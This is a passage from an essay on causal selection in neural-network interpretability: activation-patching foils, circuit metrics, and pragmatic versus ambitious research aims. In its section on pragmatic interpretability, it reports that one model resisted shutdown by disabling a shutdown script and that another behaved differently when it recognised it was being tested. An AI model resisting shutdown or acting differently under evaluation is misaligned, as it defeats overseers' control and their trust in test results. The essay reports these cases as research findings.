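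Germund Hesslow's *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) argues that we always explain why an object has some property that certain reference objects lack, and that we select the cause that accounts for the difference. We select the spark if we compare a burnt house with the same house a day earlier, and the oxygen if we compare it with a building that had a spark but no oxygen. Hesslow thought other principles of selection, including the preference for abnormal causes, were special cases in which people take normal objects as their reference.

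### How a shared cause becomes background

In activation patching, the comparison prompt corresponds to Jones. Suppose component M has the same value on the original input a and the comparison input a′, so that M(a) = M(a′). Patching then replaces the value with itself, so the noising effect (NIE) and the denoising effect (PIE) are both zero, however much the output depends on M. Edge attribution patching gives the same result, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference in activations, u(a′) − u(a), which is zero. A score of zero is therefore no evidence that a shared component is unimportant, since the component is in the background only because of the comparison we chose.

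Most studies also choose an output foil, because they measure the difference between two logits. If patching a component changes the logit for "Rome" by ΔRome and the logit for "Paris" by ΔParis, its effect is

ΔRome − ΔParis

A component that raises both logits by 2 scores zero, even if the model would not have named a city at all without it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, gives an everyday example. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either.

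Activation patching is therefore usually contrastive in two ways. The input foil removes whatever the two runs compute alike, and the output foil removes whatever favours both answers equally. Researchers can choose the two foils separately, but they often go together, as "Paris" does with the Louvre prompt because it is the right answer.

Lipton thought Jones was only a substitute. Ideally, we would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, which is impossible. With a neural network we can get much closer to this, because we can rerun the same prompt with one component changed. But the component's new value still comes from the comparison prompt, so the choice of that prompt still matters.

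### What the indirect-object prompts share

The MIB benchmark fixes its comparison prompts in advance because Mueller and colleagues think the comparison input defines the task "to a large extent". Arad and colleagues' competition on the benchmark kept the same fixed pairs. For the indirect-object task, MIB provides eight comparison prompts for each original. In one original, Nick and John are at a car dealership, and the prompt ends with "Nick offered a nail to". The correct next word is "John". Four of its comparison prompts appear here in shortened form.

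| Comparison prompt | Right answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| After Nick and John … Bob offered a nail to | none | no name repeats |
| After John and Nick … Nick offered a nail to | John | the position of the right name |
| After John and Nick … John offered a nail to | Nick | which name is right |
| After Nick and John … John offered a nail to | Nick | both the name and its position |

MIB evaluates circuits using the prompt with Bob, which is identical to the original until the third name. Since each position in a transformer receives information only from itself and earlier positions, every activation before "Bob" is the same in both runs.

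This removes some of the heads that Wang and colleagues included in their circuit. GPT-2 detects repeated names partly through "previous token heads", which act at the word after a name's first occurrence ("and" in the example) and record there which name came just before. The two prompts are identical up to and including that word, so patching these heads there has no effect. Wang and colleagues could find them because their own comparison prompts changed all three names. The heads presumably do the same work whichever comparison is used.

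We can use the other three prompts in the table to test whether a head passes later heads the position of the right name (first or second) or the name itself. If it passes the position, its output should change when we swap the position of the right name, but not when we change only which name is right. If it passes the name, we should see the opposite pattern. MIB uses these prompts in a separate track, which tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

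The same issue affects MIB's grade-school science questions, whose comparison prompts only reorder the options or change their letters. Mueller and colleagues left out changes to the content because the questions have no common template. One question asks how a tiger gets its stripes. The question and the correct option, "from its parents", stay the same in every comparison, and only the letter of the right answer changes. A circuit found with these prompts will therefore tend to omit components that help the model work out that stripes are inherited, and keep those that connect the answer to a letter. It probably shows more about how the model chooses a letter than about how it answers a science question.

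### Experiments that change the foil

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used several foils for the same decision. Their prompts list facts and rules, and the model has to write out a chain of deductions. At each step it selects one or more premises and then a rule that applies to them. For each attention head, they measured

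sufficiency = (Δpatched − Δcomparison) / (Δoriginal − Δcomparison)

where Δ is the logit of the token that is right for the original prompt minus the logit of the token that is right for the comparison prompt. This is the denoising effect as a share of the total gap, with both foils written into the formula.

Two of their comparisons lead the model to choose a different rule. The first moves the content of the right rule to a different rule number, so that the model should write, say, "Rule5" instead of "Rule2". The second keeps the rules the same and changes the premise that the model has just selected. In both cases we are asking why the model wrote one rule number rather than another, but the selected premise is background in the first and the list of rules is background in the second.

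In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring head at the point of decision had a sufficiency above 0.3 with either foil. Among the heads that read the changed information from the prompt, those that read the selected premise contributed a lot, but those that read the rules contributed much less. So the foil seems to have affected how easily patching could trace the source of the information more than how concentrated the decision was. Nguyen and colleagues also compared prompts whose worked examples search the facts in a different order. The heads that responded to this change had weaker effects, which varied more between models.

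*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studies how Gemma-2 2B infers a task, such as capitalising words, from examples in the prompt. It uses two kinds of comparison prompt to separate two kinds of information carried by the same connections. Some comparison prompts replace the example answers with random words, and others replace them with capitalised words that don't match the inputs but are still the right kind of word. Disrupting the connections from the example answers to the final position made the model give wrong answers that were still capitalised when the replacements were capitalised, and other sorts of words when the replacements were random. A researcher who used only capitalised replacements could conclude that these connections carry information about how inputs relate to outputs, and miss that they also carry information about what kind of word to write.

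*CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds circuits from features, gives the most direct measurement of how a foil changes a circuit. One experiment on toxic text in Gemma-2-2B varied only the comparison texts. With a new sample of comparison texts from the same source, 82% of the edges in either the new circuit or the original were in both. With unrelated web text, the overlap fell to 7%.

A contrastive theory predicts this kind of change, because toxic prompts differ from random web pages in topic and style as well as toxicity. But the steering vectors changed much less than the edges. Their cosine similarity to the original vector was at least 0.60, where 1 means the same direction, and they still steered the model in much the same way. Many of the edges that changed may therefore carry related information, in which case the new foil altered the list of edges more than the mechanism it describes.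 The experiment covers one kind of behaviour, and *CircuitSteer* reports that sensitivity to the foil depends on the behaviour.

### Two foils for a multiple-choice answer

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to decide which option is right and which letter to write. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies both decisions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using comparison prompts that move either the letter of the right option or its text.

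Wong, Nouwen and Gatt conclude that the models first select an option and later find its letter, but their main evidence for these two stages comes from probes, not patching. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's activations. The researchers trained probes to identify the winning option, then reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. In late layers, just before the answer, they could identify the letter but not the position. These results show when each piece of information is available, but not that the model uses it.

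Patching supports only the later stage. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the residual stream that the probes read. With either foil, the effect was negligible just after the last option and rose sharply at the final token before the answer, so changing the foil did not reveal a different stage.

The foil did matter when they patched the whole residual stream at the line break after each option, matching options by letter. In Llama, this restored 94% of the gap between the two runs when the letters had moved, but only 18% when the text had moved. In Qwen, it restored more when the text had moved (91%) than when the letters had (72%). These scores use only the logit of the original answer and have no output foil, so a component that raised the logits of all four letters would also have counted.

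### The example network with three foils

In the run we want to explain, X, M and G are on, B is off, and Y occurs. We can compare it with runs on three texts where Y does not occur. The first text has no cue, but G is on. The second is garbled, which switches G off but leaves the cue intact. The third has no cue, and G is off. The table shows how much each patch changes Y.

| Comparison text | Denoise M | Denoise G | Noise M | Noise G | Noise M and B together |
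|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, G on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cue present, G off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No cue, G off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B always scores zero by itself, because it is off in the original run and in all three comparison runs.

When only the cue is missing, denoising again finds M, and noising any single component doesn't remove Y. Noising M and B together does remove Y, but the Difference Condition selects only M for the explanation, because B has the same value in both runs. Noising B just keeps it off while we change M, as a witness does.

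With the garbled text, we find only G in both directions. M is on in both runs, so it becomes background, even though it is an actual cause of Y under the Halpern-Pearl definition and scores far higher than G under the normality rule over all text.

If the comparison case lacks both the cue and G, denoising M or G alone does not restore Y, because Y needs both. Denoising them together does. Noising G alone prevents Y, but noising M prevents Y only if B cannot fire. M and G both differ between the two cases, so the contrastive rule returns the full list of causes.

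We get the same reversal as in the previous section if we always compare with the most common kind of text on which Y does not occur. Over all text, this is text with no cue and G on, which makes up 85.5% of the total, so we select M. In the task dataset, it is text with the cue present and G off, so we select G. Such text makes up about 5% of prompts, while prompts with no cue make up about 1%. This fits Hesslow's claim that preferring the abnormal cause amounts to choosing a normal case for comparison.

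### Too many differences, backups and missing foils

Changing a single word usually produces many differences. In the MIB example, the activations before "Bob" are identical in the two cases, but nearly every activation from that point on is likely to differ at least slightly. A researcher still has to decide which differences are large enough to report. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated 30 heads in Llama, about 3% of the total, for each decision. These restored nearly all the gap for selecting premises and rules, but only 60% to 85% for deciding when to stop selecting premises.

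Lipton recognises that real cases rarely differ in only one cause, and he leaves open what to cite when several differences work together or against each other. Both happen in GPT-2, where several name movers make the right name more likely and two other heads make the wrong one more likely. The Difference Condition allows us to cite all of these heads but gives no criterion for when to stop.

Backups cause a different problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing the values of the top reading heads often did little damage, and they suspect that other heads read the same information. In the example network, B hides M's effect in the same way. B's activity differs between the original run and the patched run, not between the two texts, so we have to keep B off whichever comparison text we choose.

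For some behaviours, it is hard to find a foil. "John" is an obvious alternative to "Mary", but a model writing a poem could have continued in countless other ways. Makou and colleagues note that patching in values from another input is usually more realistic than the alternatives but requires suitable comparison examples. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, can generate these examples automatically, for instance by replacing a person or place with another of the same type. The user still chooses what kind of change to make.

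*CircuitKIT* separates changes meant to alter the answer from changes that preserve it, such as paraphrases, on the grounds that attribution patching has nothing to detect when the answer stays the same. That may be true of most paraphrases, but it isn't true of every change that preserves the answer. Swapping "Nick" and "John" only in the first half of MIB's sentence preserves the answer but can still reveal a head that tracks the position of the right name.

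Practical requirements further limit the choice of comparison. The two prompts usually need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Nguyen and colleagues also discarded pairs if the comparison changed the logit difference by less than 0.5, because dividing by a gap close to zero would make the scores unstable. The circuit therefore describes only the cases where the comparison made a clear difference.

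### Whether contrastive questions are a separate kind

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that we can answer a contrastive question by answering an ordinary one. As Lipton presents this account, we first explain why the fact occurred, then observe that it ruled out the foil. If we explain why a model wrote "Rome", we have also explained why it did not write "Paris", since it could write only one next token.

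Lipton replies that the fact often doesn't rule out the foil. Smith's paresis, for example, didn't prevent Jones from getting it too. The account also fails when the fact does rule out the foil. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude because he runs well in thin air. This may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams, if Williams runs equally well in thin air. Similarly, a component that promotes names in general may help explain why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" rather than "the", but not why it wrote "Mary" rather than "John".

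A milder version of the objection is harder to answer. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis argues that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and that we use a contrastive question to ask for a particular part of that information. He proposes that we answer by citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. An invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford, but his wish to see friends does not, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that the invitation would still pass this test if Oxford had also invited Lewis, even though it would then not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

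Even if Lewis chose the wrong test, he seems right that a foil adds no new causes. Every number in the table for the example network follows from its wiring. The contrastive rule is consistent with this because it only selects which causes to report. A reader who knows that M and G caused Y still doesn't know which of them distinguishes this text from a garbled one.

The contrastive view can also explain why two different reports may both be true. In an example from *Causal Contextualism*, an engineer says that poor road conditions caused an accident, while a detective denies this and blames a drunk driver. Both can be speaking truly if the truth of a causal claim depends on context. This is controversial, and *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the view that context settles both which factors are relevant and what the contrast is.

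Interpretability researchers can largely avoid this dispute by stating their foil. M, but not G, distinguishes the original run from a run without the cue, and G, but not M, distinguishes it from the garbled run. Both statements are true regardless of who makes them, and they do not conflict. They would appear to conflict only if two teams left out their foils and each claimed to have found the cause of Y. Social norms influence which cause people select, but Woodward similarly denies that this threatens the objectivity of causal claims in general.

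This defence does not excuse every disagreement. If two teams use the same foil and the same direction of patching on the same run, and get different scores for M, at least one of them has made a mistake. Some foils are also more useful than others. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. A complete list of the causes of the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run, and removing one might stop the car. Its owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally, because the answer is more likely to identify something to repair.

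## Selecting by the purpose of the explanation

The owner of the smoking car needs an answer that will help with the repair. Some philosophers and psychologists think causal selection works this way in general, and that the cause to report is the one the user of the explanation needs to know in order to act.

### Causes as points of intervention

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave an early version of this view in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). In the practical sense of the word "cause", one of several he distinguished, the cause of an event is whatever we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent the event. He imagined a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver blames taking the corner too fast, the county surveyor blames the road surface, and the manufacturer blames the car's design. Each names the condition that he or she can do something about. By the same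 test, an engineer who can edit a model's weights and a user who can only edit the prompt may name different causes of the same output.

Later versions add that we select the best place to intervene. Woodward gives the example of a fire that needed both a lit match and dry leaves. Someone who wants to start another fire should bring a match, because there will probably be dry leaves anyway. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove either. The match is therefore the better target for starting fires and no worse for preventing them. When either of two diseases can kill a patient by itself, the more common one is instead the better target, because preventing it saves more lives. The measure K predicts these same choices from frequencies.

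Morris and colleagues (2018) suggest that causal judgments help people track which interventions work. By repeatedly judging whether an event of some kind caused an outcome, people estimate how likely intervening on such events is to bring the outcome about. Hitchcock's *Actual Causation* (2017) argues that knowing an event's actual causes is useful because it helps us identify effects along particular paths when we plan how to reach a goal. This may explain why we would care about M's effect on Y with B held off. An engineer who knows about that direct path can plan to disable B as well as M. Fischer's *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* argues that if causal concepts are meant to guide action, we need three concepts of actual cause instead of one.

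The main weakness of this proposal is that it predicts little until we know the goal. For example, Gerstenberg and Icard's participants had no preference between the two blocked balls. Woodward points out that the proposal predicts this result if participants wanted to make the outcome happen again, but not if they wanted to prevent it. If we can choose the goal after seeing the results, the proposal can fit most of them, so a fair test has to specify the goal in advance.

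### An experiment with a known goal

In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind with 590 participants. Each participant played a game show with a teammate, and two switches determined whether they won or lost a point. One switch came on 80% of the time and the other 20%. In some games the point depended on both switches being on, and in others one was enough. Some teams were trying to win points and others to avoid losing them.

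Both switches came on, and the teammate asked why the team had won or lost the point. The teammate knew how the switches combined but not how often each came on, and could change one of them in the next round. Participants could cite either switch or say that both explanations were equally good. The table shows the chance of a good result in the next round when the point depends on both switches.

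| Goal | What the teammate can do | Change the rare switch | Change the common switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a point | Turn it on | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Win a point | Raise its chance by 20 points | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Win a point | Set its chance to 90% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Avoid a loss | Turn it off | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Avoid a loss | Lower its chance by 20 points | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Avoid a loss | Set its chance to 10% | 0.92 | 0.98 |

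If people always cited the rarer of two joint causes, they would cite the rare switch in all six cases. If they instead cite the best target, they should have no preference in the fourth case and cite the common switch in the last. The last case also shows that the argument about the match depends on a perfect intervention. When the teammate can reduce a switch's chance only to 10%, the rare switch is a worse target for at least one of the two goals.

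Participants tended to cite the better target, but they also chose "equally good" more often when explaining than when deciding which switch to change themselves. Kirfel and colleagues model this as a compromise, in which the probability of giving an explanation is proportional to

exp(β × [λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × accuracy])

Usefulness depends on how well the teammate would do by changing the switch that the explanation names. Accuracy is 1 for "equally good" and 0 for naming one switch, because both switches were causes. β determines how consistently people choose the best answer, and λ is the weight on usefulness. With a fitted λ of 0.84, the model's predictions correlated with participants' choices at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone.

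This is good evidence that people adapt their explanations to what the listener can do. However, participants chose a switch to change just before explaining, which may have made them think about interventions more than usual. The high weight on usefulness might not carry over to research papers, where the writer doesn't know what the reader will do next. Even in this study, people were reluctant to name only one cause when they knew there were two.

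### Malnutrition and infection

Woodward uses a medical case to show that the most useful cause can differ from the one with the highest K score. Suppose malnutrition kills only in combination with an infection, and any one of many infections is enough. A malnourished patient catches one of them and dies. Each infection is rarer than malnutrition, so K gives the infection the higher score. But someone who wants to prevent deaths would probably do better to treat malnutrition, because preventing one infection leaves the others.

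The difference can be large. Suppose that 30% of people are malnourished, that ten infections each affect 10% of people independently, and that anyone with malnutrition and at least one infection dies. Then 19.5% die. Eliminating one infection would reduce this to 18.4%, while eliminating malnutrition would reduce it to zero. Yet for a patient who had only one infection, K is 0.93 for the infection and 0.90 for malnutrition.

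Woodward knows of no experiments on cases like this one. He expects that a doctor filling out a death certificate would name the infection and that some public health researchers would name malnutrition, and he thinks the second answer has much in its favor. But the best target for intervention also depends on who is intervening and when. A doctor treating this patient a week earlier needed to know which infection to treat. Woodward notes that it also matters how hard a cause is to control. Lightning, for example, is rare but very hard to control.

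He also discusses a rival rationale for selection, causal attribution, which he credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng. On this account, people treat selection as a kind of diagnosis. If either of two diseases would produce a patient's symptoms, we should guess the more common one. When causes act together, people may instead ask what was probably missing when the effect did not occur. The usual reason there is no fire is that nobody lit a match, so when there is a fire, people cite the match.

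Diagnosing a case is odd when we already know that both causes were present, as participants in these experiments did. Woodward replies that the intervention account also explains judgments about one occasion by what would be useful on others. He thinks attribution deserves more study, and Cheng's evidence for it was still unpublished when Woodward wrote.

Attribution would suit an engineer who wants to know where to look when a behaviour is missing. In the example network, M is off in 90% of all text and G in 5%, so when Y doesn't occur, M is the first component to check. On the task dataset, M is off in 1% of prompts and G in 5%, so the engineer should check G first.

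### Three purposes in the example network

The example network has the same structure as the medical case. Y needs G and either M or B, just as death needs malnutrition and some infection. Suppose that many other behaviours also need G, but none of them uses M or B. Disabling G would damage those behaviours, whereas treating malnutrition probably has other benefits. Which components to report then depends on what the reader wants to do.

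Someone who wants to know what happened in this run needs to know about M, because it carried the cue to the output. B did nothing. G was also a cause, but a reader who takes the network's general processing for granted learns little from being told that G was on.

Someone who wants to remove Y without harming other behaviours needs to know about M and B. The explanation should include B even though it was off throughout the run, because the question is what would happen after an intervention, and B would then take over from M.

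Someone who wants to stop Y regardless of the damage elsewhere needs to know only about G, because disabling that one component is enough. A developer might reasonably accept the damage for a short time in an emergency, but disabling G would be a poor permanent repair.

### Scores for keeping, removing and isolating a behaviour

Researchers can measure how well a circuit serves some of these purposes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did so in their study of pinned witnesses, using three scores. Let A be the set of all candidate components and C the circuit. Let Y(S) be the model's average logit difference on the original prompts when the components in a set S take their values from the comparison prompts and everything else computes as usual. Then

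Faithfulness = (Y(A∖C) − Y(A)) / (Y(∅) − Y(A))

Kill = (Y(∅) − Y(C)) / (Y(∅) − Y(A))

Net = min(1, Kill) − average of max(0, Killⱼ) over the other tasks j

Here A∖C is everything outside the circuit, and Y(∅) is the result for the intact model. Faithfulness is the usual measure, written in this notation. Kill measures how much of the behaviour disappears when we patch only the circuit. Net subtracts the average damage that patching the same circuit does to other tasks. The maximum in the last term means that improving one task cannot offset harm to another.

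We can calculate these scores for the example network, using a comparison text that has no cue and leaves G off. For simplicity, we assume that the other tasks all fail completely without G.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G and M | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

G is the smallest circuit with a perfect kill score, and {M, B} is the only one with a perfect net score. The smallest faithful circuits are {G, M} and {G, B}. M alone scores zero on all three measures, although it is the best short answer to what carried the cue in this run. None of these measures is designed to identify what happened in a run, so a researcher who wants to know that needs a test of actual causation.

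Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared several ways of ranking attention heads in language models on 15 combinations of model and task. For each ranking, they measured circuits of increasing size and averaged the scores, giving more weight to small circuits. The table shows their method, JuntaLearner (with one configuration per model), and four alternatives. One alternative, MAttr, also learns its ranking by training. The other three rank heads by how much they help the task, so heads that work against it come last.

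| Ranking method | Mean faithfulness | Mean kill | Mean net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

On average, the methods rank in a fairly similar order on every score, but the scores conflict more clearly for particular models and tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative for three, so removing its circuits for those three tended to damage other tasks more than the intended one. This is probably because EAP-IG ranked many of the same heads highly for different tasks. The average overlap between its top heads for different tasks was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for noising one head at a time. These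 shared heads seem more like G than M.

MAttr was more faithful than JuntaLearner in eight of the 15 combinations, but JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in 12 and the higher net score in 13. We should expect this because, during training, MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, as a kill test does.

The choice of how to average over circuit sizes can also reverse a comparison. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen3, one ranking of components recovered the behaviour even with very small circuits. Another recovered nothing until the circuit contained about 1% of the components, and then exceeded the full model's performance. The second ranking did better on both of the MIB benchmark's summaries of faithfulness, though only slightly on one, but the first did better, by 0.76 to 0.59, when the average gave small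 circuits more weight. Performance with small circuits matters if the goal is a circuit that a person can read, but it might not if the goal is to compress a model.

I think these results show that choosing a score amounts to choosing a purpose, at least in part.

Faithfulness suits someone who wants a small part of the model that can do the task, kill suits someone who wants to disable the task, and net suits someone who wants to disable it selectively. Even with net, the researcher must decide which other tasks to include and how much each one matters. With four other tasks in the average, destroying one of them completely lowers the score by only 0.25, which is reasonable only if all four matter equally. The score also doesn't measure damage to behaviours left out of the average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores, which lets readers with different purposes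 use the same study.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how early in a project to commit to a purpose. Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability among six orientations in the field, and leading supporters of each set out their positions in late 2025.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a goal related to making advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal, and uses the simplest method that works.

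The main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that represents awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. For this purpose, they did not need to know which components produce that awareness.

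Sometimes the useful cause is outside the network. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They reported an unclear prompt as the cause, without looking for a circuit.

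The team also criticises its own earlier work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more readable features. It had measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the activations, but could not say how much accuracy anyone needed. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. For instance, the team had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

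*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once, including ones the programmer didn't know about. He also argues that a fix is fragile if nobody knows why it works, like getting broken software to run by changing settings at random. Future models will probably differ from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them.

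Gao looks for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. His team trains models with very few connections, where about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as identifying indirect objects. They replace everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, not just the task's prompts. The circuit therefore has to include processing that it could have omitted if the averages came only from the task's prompts. Gao admits that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of.

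In the example network, an ambitious explanation would be the complete set of rules for M, B, G and Y. A reader could use it to work out the right answer for each of the three purposes, so ambitious researchers can postpone choosing a purpose until someone has a question. Such an explanation is hard to produce for a real model. One commenter on Gao's post argues that no person could keep all the relevant detail in mind, and that self-repair and heads that work against a task make even approximate answers hard to trust.

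### Whether purposes make explanation a matter of taste

If the right explanation depends on what the reader wants, it may seem that a researcher can defend any explanation by finding a reader who likes it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, offer a theory that avoids this. They measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's decisions:

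goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward before it

They illustrate this with a house that burned down because it had a thatched roof and there was a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, is deciding whether to replace it. The roof and the drought are equally informative about how the fire started, but only the roof helps Bob decide. If Bob might also be thinking of moving to a wetter area, the drought could be just as useful to him. But if he already knows that droughts cause fires, it is better to mention the roof.

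The purpose of an explanation gives a better reason for leaving out GPT-2's first MLP than the fact that it is always active. Most readers of a paper on indirect objects already assume that early layers do some general processing, so naming the MLP would not change what they do, though a reader who planned to delete that layer would need to know about it.

The best answer for Bob depends on what actually causes fires, not on what he prefers. Similarly, once someone has stated a purpose, the facts determine which components serve it. Anyone who wanted to remove one task from Qwen3 without harming the others would have been wrong to rely on EAP-IG for three of the tasks, whatever kind of explanation they preferred.

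*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) similarly argues that no division of a network into parts is uniquely correct, and that we should judge each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Prediction and intervention are fairly easy to test. Understanding is harder to test, and giving it as the purpose tells readers little about which causes to report.

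### Useful handles that do not explain

A component can be useful to change without explaining anything about a particular run. For example, an engineer who wants to remove Y must disable B, but "Y occurred because B was off" is false. Collingwood's practical sense of "cause" makes it easy to mistake a useful target for an explanation, because it identifies causes by what we can control.

Harding and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every "because" statement to cite an actual cause, which rules out B. Usefulness then only helps to choose among actual causes. We can still tell the engineer to disable B, but that answers how to remove Y, not why Y occurred.

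This reply works, but it makes the purpose rule depend on a separate theory of actual causation. It also means a successful intervention is not enough to establish an explanation. Clarifying the prompt stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, which fits the explanation that the model was confused. But a model that preferred to finish its work and gave way only to explicit orders might have behaved the same way. The intervention alone does not distinguish between these explanations, though the written reasoning supports confusion.

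### Purposes that nobody can list in advance

Safety researchers often don't know what they will need an explanation for. They may want to prepare for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that the benefits of the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to predict, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises measuring progress by chosen safety tasks.

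Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and thinks some of the field should pursue it. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it, and recommend checking after a few weeks whether it has led to anything testable. They add that a proxy task can be about understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Proxy tasks help with purposes that resemble them, but the team warns that they can mislead. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions would pass a test made of such admissions and miss real strategic deception.

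When a speaker can't list the listener's possible decisions, Harding and colleagues suggest citing the cause that would help the listener score most often in an imagined "manipulation game". In this game, circumstances vary as they normally do and the listener picks one variable to change. The listener scores a point whenever some change to that variable would reverse the outcome.

Across all text, changing M or B in the example network can reverse the outcome whenever the cue is absent and G is on, which is 85.5% of the time. Changing G can reverse it only when the cue is present, which is 10% of the time. M and B tie, but B was not an actual cause, so we should report M. On the task dataset, changing M or B can reverse the outcome about 1% of the time and changing G can reverse it 99% of the time, so we should report G.

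The game therefore gives the same answers here as the normality rule, and it depends on the reference distribution in the same way. A researcher who doesn't know what readers will do with an explanation still has to decide which texts those readers are likely to care about. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs more work for scientific questions, where the person asking may never face a particular decision.

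## Selecting by stability, specificity and level of description

Foils, norms and purposes all come from outside the network. Some philosophers of science hope to rank causes without them, by comparing the causal relations themselves. Much of this work builds on three properties that Woodward described. A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. It is specific if many different states of the cause lead to many different states of the effect, as with a radio's tuning dial but not its power switch. It is proportional if the description of the cause includes everything that matters to the effect and nothing that doesn't.

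If one of these properties settled the matter, two researchers with quite different goals should select the same components.

### Whether DNA is special among the causes of a protein

Biologists and philosophers have argued about a similar question for decades. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA) and reads the mRNA three bases at a time. Transfer RNAs (tRNAs) match each triplet to an amino acid, one of the protein's building blocks. Biologists usually say that the DNA determines the protein, and they treat the tRNAs, enzymes and other molecules involved as machinery. Supporters of the causal parity thesis object that all of these are causes and nothing justifies singling out the DNA.

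*Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber 2017) examines several replies. Kenneth Waters proposed that we select the "actual difference makers", the causes that vary in a population and whose variation accounts for at least some of the variation in the effect. In bacteria, DNA sequences vary from gene to gene while the rest of the machinery stays much the same, so only DNA qualifies. In animals and plants, the agents that cut and rejoin RNA copies also vary, so Waters adds that DNA is the more specific cause.

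Weber objects that this makes the role of DNA depend on which population we choose. Immature red blood cells make only haemoglobin, so their genes are not actual difference makers, yet the genes seem to do the same job there as in other cells. Waters could reply that we think so only because most cells make many proteins.

On the indirect-object dataset, Waters's rule has the same problem as the normality rule, because it would exclude any head that only signals a repeated name.

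### Specificity

Woodward's definition of specificity, which Weber quotes, requires a mapping from states of the cause to states of the effect. Each state of the cause should lead to only one state of the effect, not too many states of the cause should lead to the same effect, and most states of the effect should result from some state of the cause. In bacteria, DNA meets this standard almost perfectly as a cause of RNA. mRNA is a slightly less specific cause of protein, because several triplets can code for the same amino acid.

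In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (Weber, 2017), Weber responds to a quantitative version by Griffiths and colleagues. Their measure uses information theory, and we can write it as

specificity = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, when someone sets the cause at random, and H(E | do(C)) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the setting. A stretch of 300 bases has 4³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so DNA can determine up to 600 bits of an RNA copy. If one RNA copy can be cut and rejoined in 500 ways, the choice among them determines at most 9 bits.

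In the example network, no component can score above 1 bit, because each is either on or off. The scores also depend on how often we turn the component on and on the texts that supply the background. The table gives the scores with B kept off.

| How often we set the component on | M, all text | G, all text | M, task dataset | G, task dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
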